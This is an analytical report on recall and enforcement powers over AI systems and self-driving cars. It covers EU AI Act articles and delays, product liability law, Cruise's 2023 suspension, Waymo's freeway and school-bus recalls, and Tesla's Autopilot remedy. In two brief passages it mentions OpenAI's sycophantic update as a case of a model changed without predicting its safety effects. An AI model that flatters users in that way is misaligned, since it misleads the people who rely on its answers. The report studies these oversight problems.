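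For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device rules already require reports of deaths and injuries.

Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, even if no incident has occurred. Anyone can file a complaint that prompts an evaluation. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter limit. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban the system in its own country or have it withdrawn or recalled there.

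The ban can then spread across the EU. Under the amended law, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the measure counts as justified if no other country or EU official objects within three months, and the other countries must then restrict the system too. If someone objects, the European Commission has six months from the original notification to decide. A provider could therefore be barred from one country within weeks and keep selling in the other 26 for half a year.

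Under Article 82, an authority can order a company to remove the risk from an AI system that is dangerous even though it meets every requirement. This power covers only high-risk systems. If an authority finds that any other AI system is dangerous but breaks no rule in the Act, it has nothing to enforce under Article 79 and has to turn to another law.

Article 80 lets authorities overrule a provider's decision to classify its own system as low-risk, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to escape the rules. According to Smuha, the maximum fine under the Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That maximum applies to prohibited practices, while fines for breaching the high-risk duties are capped at €15 million or 3%.

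### What applies now and what has to wait

Most of these powers have little to act on yet. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* gives two starting dates for the provider's duty to correct or recall:

- **December 2, 2027**, for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and emergency calls.
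- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and toys.

Articles 73 and 79 are in a different chapter, which has applied since August 2, 2026, so the duty to report serious incidents is formally in force. It has no practical effect yet, because it falls on providers of high-risk systems, and no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules start. This reasoning comes from Commission slides in Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), which use a different article as their example, but it applies equally to Article 73. The Commission's guidance on reporting, due by August 2025, was also still missing in July 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

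Authorities can enforce only part of the AI Act today. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the rules that already apply, which are the bans on certain practices, the transparency rules, and the duties on general-purpose models and staff training. An authority could now use Article 79 against a toy that manipulates children in a harmful way, which the Act prohibits, but not against one that is simply unreliable. Some countries aren't ready to do even that, because they hadn't yet appointed their authorities when Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in July, almost a year after the deadline.

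The delay will have a lasting effect because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system released during the delay adds to this exempt group. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private company could keep using an exempt system indefinitely. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to improve the design of an older system, even if it is dangerous.

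Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so fewer products will count as high-risk. Cars remain outside the Act's main regime. The Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, and national vehicle authorities deal with dangerous cars under separate law.

### Other EU laws on consumer goods, robots and liability

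The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, fills part of the gap for consumers. It requires that a product present no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Authorities judging this can consider whether the product learns or changes over time. A manufacturer that believes its product is dangerous must act immediately, withdrawing or recalling it if necessary, and must warn customers. In a recall, it generally has to offer a choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund. So a family with a dangerous talking toy has protection that the AI Act's definition of recall doesn't give them. It is less clear whether the regulation covers software sold without a physical product.

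Robots will come under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. It requires an outside body to check machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, and manufacturers must correct, withdraw or recall machines that break its rules. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime to avoid overlapping rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. These must include incident reporting and apply by August 2, 2028. Until then, a factory robot that learns will have to meet general machinery rules but not the AI Act's specific requirements, such as those on training data.

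The new Product Liability Directive makes it more expensive to leave a dangerous product on the market, though it doesn't let anyone order a recall. EU countries have to put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software as a product, whether in a device or on its own, except for free open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. Damage includes medically recognized psychological harm.

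Proving a defect in a machine-learning system is hard for an outsider, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. A manufacturer also remains liable for a defect that comes from an update, or from its failure to supply a safety update, as long as the software is under its control. Courts can take a recall into account when they judge whether a product was defective. This might make companies slower to announce one, but liability for injuries that a prompt recall would have prevented should give them a stronger reason to act quickly.

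US liability law varies by state, and courts are still working out whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the death of a 14-year-old user to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who can act | Test | Deadlines | Strongest measures |
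|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles | NHTSA | Unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one | Company reports within 5 working days; none for an order | Ordered recall; fines up to about $139 million |
| California driverless permits | DMV | Vehicles not safe for the public | Suspension can be immediate | Limits on service; suspension or loss of permit |
| US medical devices | FDA | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Company reports a recall within 10 working days; hearing within 10 days of an order | Order to stop distribution and use, then a recall |
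| US consumer goods | CPSC | Substantial product hazard | Company reports within 24 hours | Ordered recall after a hearing; fines up to $17.15 million |
| EU high-risk AI (from December 2027 or August 2028) | National authorities | Breach of the AI Act, or a risk despite compliance | Incident reports in 2, 10 or 15 days; correction within 15 working days | Ban, withdrawal or recall; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
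| EU consumer goods | National authorities | More than a minimal, acceptable risk | Company acts immediately | Ban, withdrawal or recall; fines set by each country |

The largest gap in the table is standalone software in the United States. A chatbot that gives lethal advice about drug doses isn't a vehicle, may not be an "article", and is a medical device only if its developer intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A company can often avoid the medical device category by stating that its product doesn't give medical advice, even if millions of people use it for that.

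Systems that change after approval are the other weak point. California's permits don't cover this gap, and NHTSA never approved the first version of the software. The FDA has adapted the most, by letting device makers describe future changes and then make them without a new review if they stay within the plan. Like the AI Act's arrangement for systems that keep learning, this depends on developers being able to predict how a change will affect safety, which OpenAI failed to do with its sycophantic update.

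### Should regulators have broader powers?

One of the two main arguments companies make against stronger rules is that inconsistent or premature rules hold back products that would save lives. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026) supports the SELF DRIVE Act because it would replace a confusing mix of state laws with a single national one, and suggests that such a law could save more than 30,000 lives a year. Saving that many would require self-driving cars to replace nearly all human driving and prevent most road deaths, and even Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to show a lower death rate than human drivers.

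A mistaken suspension can hurt people. Suspending Waymo's whole fleet for a week would lead to about 12 more injury crashes if people drove the same 4 million miles themselves, based on the injury rates that Waymo reports for its cars and for human drivers. A regulator that is blamed only for accidents it failed to prevent may overlook this harm.

The second argument is that companies can't comply with rules before anyone has worked out the details. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes how industry and some governments argued for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission agreed that the original timetable was too short, but it also notes in its own slides that the standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. The missing standards were a good reason to delay detailed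 requirements on data and documentation, but a much weaker reason to delay the duty to report a death.

Safety advocates reply that regulators already depend too heavily on what companies tell them. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for every version of a driving system before sale, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. This would do much to close the gap on software updates. But Michael Brooks, who heads the Center for Auto Safety, objected at a House hearing in January that companies wouldn't routinely have to submit these documents to NHTSA (Smart Cities Dive). In written testimony on the draft, Brooks (2026) added that companies could launch a service without notifying the public and would report less about crashes than they do now. If Brooks is right, the bill would replace California's regulators, who read a safety case before release,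 with a federal agency that might see it only after an accident.

Advocates also make a strong case that NHTSA's procedure is too slow for software. It suits a part that wears out gradually in some cars, but a bad update can put the same fault in every car overnight. The FDA's procedure for medical devices would be a reasonable model for vehicles. NHTSA could suspend a driving system, or bar it from one type of road, as soon as it found a reasonable probability of serious harm, and the company would get a hearing within 10 days. A mistaken order would then interrupt service for days, whereas at present a company determined to resist can keep a dangerous system running for years.

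## How have self-driving cars been taken off the road?

California has ordered both leading US robotaxi companies to stop driving in places where they had been carrying passengers. In October 2023, the state's DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering closed construction zones. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars in other states, Waymo stopped driving on freeways in other states, and each filed a federal recall. Cruise never ran a driverless service again, but Waymo still carries passengers on city streets.

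### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

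The car moved the second time because of a safety feature. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which triggered the pullover. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software failed to keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

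Another driver caused the first impact, so the case against Cruise rests mainly on its car then dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise later told NHTSA that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles, so road testing would probably have missed the fault. A hazard list might have caught it, because an engineer can foresee the danger of a car moving while someone is underneath before it ever happens.

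### What Cruise left out

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out how it had dealt with the authorities, and published the firm's report in January 2024. By the time Cruise met state and federal officials on October 3, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's staff planned to play the video and let officials draw their own conclusions. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Journalists got a shorter clip that ended when the car first stopped.

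The DMV later said that it too had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop, and had learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. The DMV received a full copy on October 13.

Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Cruise paid for the investigation, so the finding on intent calls for some caution, although the report is harsh about almost everything else. Whatever the leaders intended, people on the street remained at risk for three weeks after the crash, because Cruise kept its driverless cars running and they all had the same fault.

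On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, effective immediately. It found that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every other city, and on November 7 it filed a recall of 950 cars, with new software that would keep a car still after a crash like this one. The driverless cars were already parked by then, so the recall had no immediate effect on safety, but it would have mattered if the cars had gone back into service.

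### The end of Cruise

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that November. In December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. Three penalties followed in 2024:

- The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information about the crash.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had omitted the dragging.
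- In a deal with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

All three penalties were for what Cruise left out of its accounts of the crash, not for the crash itself. They totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It spent 2024 slowly returning to the road with safety drivers while Waymo expanded, and in December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

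General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The crash can't be the whole explanation, since Cruise had been losing large sums for years and General Motors might have given up anyway. But the suspension took away Cruise's revenue from driverless rides and gave its main competitor a year's lead, which made both problems worse.

California had already tried a milder measure. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. This left fewer cars on the road, but they all ran the same software as before, including the one that dragged the pedestrian seven weeks later.

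### Waymo's cars enter construction zones

Waymo's problems on freeways began in Phoenix, where one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19, according to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA. The company's Field Safety Committee started reviewing them on April 20. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

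Those measures didn't prevent the next failure. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures would help a car that misses a sign on a ramp more than one that steers through a row of cones to avoid another hazard.

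*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple who were riding in a robotaxi in May when it sped through a freeway construction zone while police pursued it. A video of a chase spread widely, but the public learned of the other entries into construction zones only from the recall report in June. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman called the video "the tip of the iceberg" and pointed out that Waymo had apparently not acted immediately after the first event on April 11.

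This criticism is a little harsh on Waymo about the first event, because one missed sign could have been a fluke. It is much stronger about what followed, because five cars made the same mistake in one day in April, and Waymo let its cars back onto freeways with a fix that addressed only one way of entering a closed zone.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips the day after the May entries into construction zones and kept them stopped for more than five weeks. In its statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), Waymo referred to "an area of improvement" and to freeway limits it had adopted voluntarily. The recall report, however, calls the problem a defect. It covers 3,871 vehicles, every car with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver.

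### The June repair

NHTSA received Waymo's report on June 12. It acknowledged the recall on June 17 in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which described the remedy as still under development, though Waymo had started installing it on June 16. Waymo's driverless cars began to return to freeways on June 25, and all of them had the new software by June 29.

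The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones, how it identifies planned closures, and how its remote staff can help a car that has entered a zone.

This design was sensible because only part of it depended on the car recognizing a closure in time. A car that missed the cones might still detect the machinery and slow down, and a person could then help it leave. Slowing down wouldn't keep the car out of the closure, but it would give workers more time to get out of the way.

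The repair was also quick for a vehicle recall. Three weeks after Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall, every affected car had the remedy. Waymo owned all the cars, so it didn't have to notify other owners or wait for them to visit a garage.

### New entries and a state ban

Waymo's cars started entering closed lanes again in the fall. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's later recall report lists eight events between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Including the 13 in the earlier report, the cars entered closed lanes at least 24 times in seven months.

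News reports disagree about when three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the date as November 5. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the event in the previous week, which fits the three entries that Waymo reported for November 9. The later date is more likely. It is also worse for Waymo, which, according to Wilkins, had updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". If the cars entered the Burlingame closure on November 9, the update failed within three days.

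About a day after the Burlingame entries, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around them, and that an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The restriction applied to the permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo could still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

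The public learned of the ban six days later, on November 17, when Waymo said it had halted driverless freeway trips everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the trips had been available: the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, plus Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California had no authority. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that the wider halt was temporary and that it would use the time to "evaluate our performance".

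### Two recalls on the same day

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering all 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles because it included only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways. News stories give different numbers because they are about different recalls.

The first recall is for closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The second is for situations where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The software probably assumed that the officer had stopped directing traffic, whereas a human driver would usually assume that the officer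 was still there.

Waymo finished installing the software repair for this second fault on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. The filing therefore didn't make the cars safer, but it put the fault on the public record, where NHTSA can check whether the repair works. For closed lanes, Waymo filed the recall first, and the repair is still to come.

Restricting the cars to city streets would not have avoided the manual-control fault, because officers direct traffic at ordinary intersections. Waymo had to repair the fault or stop driving wherever an officer might appear, which could be almost anywhere in a city.

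### Isolated incidents or a pattern?

Waymo and the DMV agree on most of the facts but disagree about their significance. Waymo told reporters that the freeway episodes were "largely isolated incidents" and that the closed-lane events in the fall had caused no collisions or injuries. It also pointed to its overall record of fewer crashes than human drivers. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the new entries came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for the similar incidents in May.

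The DMV has the better case. "Isolated" is a poor description of at least 24 entries, especially when several cars made the same mistake at the same closure. Waymo's crash comparison doesn't cover freeways, so it isn't evidence against the charge. Waymo's own rule is to judge a problem by its worst plausible outcome, so a car driving at speed into a lane where people are working should be treated as seriously as a death.

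Some of the evidence is weaker than the total of 24 entries into closures implies. Seven happened on one day in May and five on one day in April, and entries by cars with identical software aren't independent evidence against it. The software misread fewer than 24 closures. Waymo's fleet also grew between spring and fall, so the rate of entries per freeway mile may have fallen, although Waymo would have to publish its freeway mileage to show it.

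Nobody knows how often human drivers enter closed lanes either, though about 900 people a year die in crashes in US work zones, nearly all of which involve human drivers. Waymo's cars may have been no worse than people at this task, but the DMV didn't need to settle that question. It has to decide whether a company's cars are safe enough for their permit, and a fault that returns after two attempts to fix it is good evidence that the company doesn't yet understand it.

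Waymo also responded more slowly in the fall than in the spring. In May it stopped freeway trips the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In October and early November it recorded eight events over five weeks and still had driverless cars on freeways on November 9. The company had been through the same problem five months earlier and knew how it could develop, though each event may have looked minor on its own.

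At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix for closed lanes. Potter reports that the DMV has set no date for lifting the ban and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. That proof will be hard to produce without driverless freeway miles. Waymo will have to rely on closed tracks, simulation and cars with a specialist at the wheel, and it had used at least some of these methods before the June fix.

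### Why a simple restriction worked better than a repair

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, spring 2026 | Waymo, fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | One pedestrian dragged | 13 entries into construction zones | 11 entries into closed lanes |
| Who first stopped the cars | DMV, 22 days after the crash | Waymo, 1 day after the May entries | DMV, 2 days after the last entries |
| What stopped | All driverless operation | Driverless freeway trips | Driverless freeway trips |
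| Recall report | 36 days after the crash | 25 days after the May entries | 10 days after the last entries |
| Vehicles recalled | 950 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Return to service | Never | After about five weeks | None by the end of November |

In all three episodes, people were safer because the cars stopped driving in the dangerous situation well before any recall. Software can keep a car off freeways much more easily than it can recognize every arrangement of cones. Once the company removes freeways from the routes a car may take, the car no longer has to interpret freeway closures. Waymo's interim measure for flooded roads was weaker because it depended partly on weather alerts.

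A restriction like this is possible only if the fault is confined to certain places or conditions. Waymo could stop using freeways and keep most of its business. Cruise's cars might have hit a pedestrian on any street they served, so the only effective restriction was to stop driving without a human in the car.

A freeway ban also makes passengers' trips slower and moves cars onto city streets, where crashes are generally more frequent per mile. For a few weeks, these drawbacks matter little compared with the danger to road workers, but they would matter more if the ban lasted for years. They give both Waymo and the DMV a reason to want a repair that works.

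The companies could stop their cars quickly because each owned its fleet. Waymo can change where its cars may drive without any customer's agreement, and the change can reach the whole fleet within a day. A carmaker that has sold its vehicles can send new software, but it usually can't stop the owners from driving, and removing a feature they paid for is likely to cause a dispute. The robotaxi cases are therefore close to the best that any recall of a physical product can achieve.

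### How much did the permits and honesty matter?

California's DMV acted faster than the federal recall system both times it used its permit powers. It barred Waymo from freeways eight days before Waymo filed its recall, and suspended Cruise two weeks before Cruise filed. Both companies filed without a federal order, and the gap would have been much longer if NHTSA had needed to force a recall.

But a permit helps only if the regulator knows what happened. The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise, and it didn't have the full video for the first half of that time. It acted against Waymo within two days of the last reported entries, when it already had the May incidents on record and a video of the traffic break was circulating. Waymo itself responded fastest in May, when it stopped freeway trips before any regulator had publicly ordered it to. A good company can act before a regulator because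 it sees its own logs first, but permits are still needed for when a company sees a problem in its logs and keeps driving for weeks.

Honesty may be only part of the reason Waymo kept most of its business while Cruise lost everything. It clearly mattered in Cruise's case, since misrepresentation was one of the DMV's stated grounds for the suspension and the basis of every later penalty. Waymo gave NHTSA dates, counts and causes for its spring entries, and the DMV hasn't publicly accused Waymo of hiding anything.

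The difference has other possible explanations. Cruise's car had badly injured someone, while Waymo reported no injuries from its closed-lane events. Waymo's fault was limited to one type of road. The April 2026 rules also gave the DMV an explicit alternative to a full suspension. Two cases are too few to tell how much each of these contributed.

Waymo also wasn't fully open with the public. Passengers who took a freeway trip in Phoenix in early May had no way of knowing that six of its cars had recently driven into closed construction zones there, because Waymo didn't describe those events publicly until June. Regulators received the information they needed to act, but these passengers couldn't consider the incidents when choosing a route.

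## Does a software recall remove the danger?

A software recall nearly always reaches the cars, but it may not fix the fault. In November 2025 Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected robotaxis to keep them from driving past stopped school buses. A year later, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that update. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because its Autopilot controls might not prevent misuse. It has updated almost 99% of them, but NHTSA opened an investigation into whether that remedy was good enough. Finding out whether a repair works takes longer than counting the products that received it, and needs different evidence.

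### How many cars get the repair?

The average vehicle recall leaves about a third of the cars unrepaired, but remote updates repair a much larger share. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), Tesla had updated 94.4% of the cars in its Autopilot recall by the middle of 2024, about six months after filing it. A later edition of the report (2026) shows that the share had reached 98.8% by the end of 2025. At the average repair rate, about 695,000 cars would still lack the repair, instead of 23,728.

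Another Tesla recall, over software that might not detect an unlatched hood, reached 99.3% of 1.85 million cars in about two years, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

The last few cars take a long time to update. Tesla updated only 1,858 more in the final quarter of 2025. Some of the remaining cars may be wrecked or in storage, although Tesla's report lists none as unreachable. Waymo owned every car that needed its school bus update, so it avoided this delay and finished in 12 days.

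### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) notes that earlier incidents were likely, since the fleet was already driving about two million miles a week.

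Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated August 20, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo's cars had long used a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and as a result a car waiting at a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. OpenAI's sycophantic update similarly combined changes that had each looked fine when assessed separately.

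Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on October 30 to send out a fix before the next regular release, and the cars received it between November 5 and 17. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it planned to file a recall for the fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later. The company filed the recall report on December 10, when every car already had the fix.

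### The violations in Austin

The Austin school district (Austin ISD) could check the repair because all 519 of its buses have cameras that record passing cars. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 violations by November 20, or about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

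Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at responding to school buses.

The district also complained that five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. All 19 happened by November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo didn't finish updating its cars until November 17. The cars involved in the five later violations may therefore still have had the old software. If so, Waymo reassured the district too early, but these violations aren't evidence that the repair failed.

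Later violations are much harder to excuse. On December 1 a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than in November (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

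Those five came in about five and a half weeks of school, allowing for holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected about eight, and five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in six. Austin's count therefore doesn't show that the update made any difference, but it doesn't rule out an improvement either, especially as Waymo was expanding its service in the city.

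### One symptom, several causes

At least one of the later violations had a different cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes it. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

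The car had behaved correctly until a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. An update that stops the software from considering whether the car is blocking the bus wouldn't prevent that mistake. Waymo would have to train its assistants better, show them a clearer picture, or bar them from overruling a car that has already stopped for a bus. Five human drivers also wrongly passed the bus, but the car would probably have obeyed the law if it hadn't requested help.

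Koopman, the self-driving safety researcher, doubts that the recall report explains even the earlier violations. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or slow down, whereas the report describes cars that yield to a bus and then set off again. Waymo's own numbers give him some support, since the company linked only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. The update did include other improvements to how cars behave around school buses, but the report doesn't say what they were or which violations they should have prevented.

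Koopman also disputes Waymo's comparison with human drivers. He estimates that Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 among other drivers. This exaggerates the difference, because a robotaxi drives roughly four times as far as a private car. Correcting for mileage would reduce the gap from about twelvefold to threefold, so Waymo would still be worse than human drivers. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number in December 2025 (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025)), but outsiders can't calculate a rate unless someone publishes the answer.

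### What NHTSA's recall query found

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the remedy failed.

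NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the remedy is serious, but it doesn't prove that the update failed to make the cars safer. The cars had been driving with the fault for only about two months when Waymo completed the update, and almost a year has passed since. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the eight school months after. Then 60% of the incidents would have followed the update, even though the rate had fallen from ten a month to fewer than four. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled during 2026, which would tend to increase the number of later incidents.

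The public can't do this calculation with the real figures, because NHTSA keeps both the total and Waymo's own count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing. Austin's numbers suggest that the total is much higher than the published reports show. The district had recorded 19 violations before the update was complete and only five more by mid-January. If most incidents came after the update, NHTSA must know of many others, whether from later months, other cities or Waymo's own logs.

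Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If this is right, it is good evidence that something changed in Austin. The district's schools were open for roughly 19 weeks between the end of March and early November. Even at one citation a month, the chance of receiving none in that time would be about 1%.

But the reply doesn't show that the recall worked. The violations continued for weeks after the November 2025 update, so later changes probably account for most of the improvement. Citations also undercount incidents, because a driver gets one only if a camera records the violation or an officer sees it. The first event in Waymo's chronology, on September 22, for example, didn't lead to a citation.

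### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Waymo had to repair a car's behavior, but Tesla's recall had to change drivers' behavior, which is harder to do with software. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 relevant to its investigation (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Another 145 happened when cars left slippery roads, and 111 when drivers had switched off the steering by accident. Thirteen of the crashes were fatal.

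NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. The agency called the result foreseeable misuse, so Tesla couldn't simply blame the drivers.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of Tesla's remedy:

- **A simpler way to turn Autopilot on.** Drivers who choose this setting lose the cruise control as well when they accidentally override the steering, so the car slows down and they notice.
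- **Stricter attention checks** near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads.
- **Closer monitoring** just after the driver turns Autopilot on.
- **A one-week suspension** for drivers whom the system has repeatedly had to cut off.
- **Larger warnings**, higher on the screen, in two models.

The first of these was off by default on cars already on the road, and a driver who turned it on could turn it off again while driving. Tesla's 98.8% completion rate therefore includes cars whose owners never used an important part of the repair. The remedy also still allowed drivers to use Autopilot on ordinary city streets, and only made the checks there stricter. Limiting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for would have relied much less on drivers paying attention to warnings.

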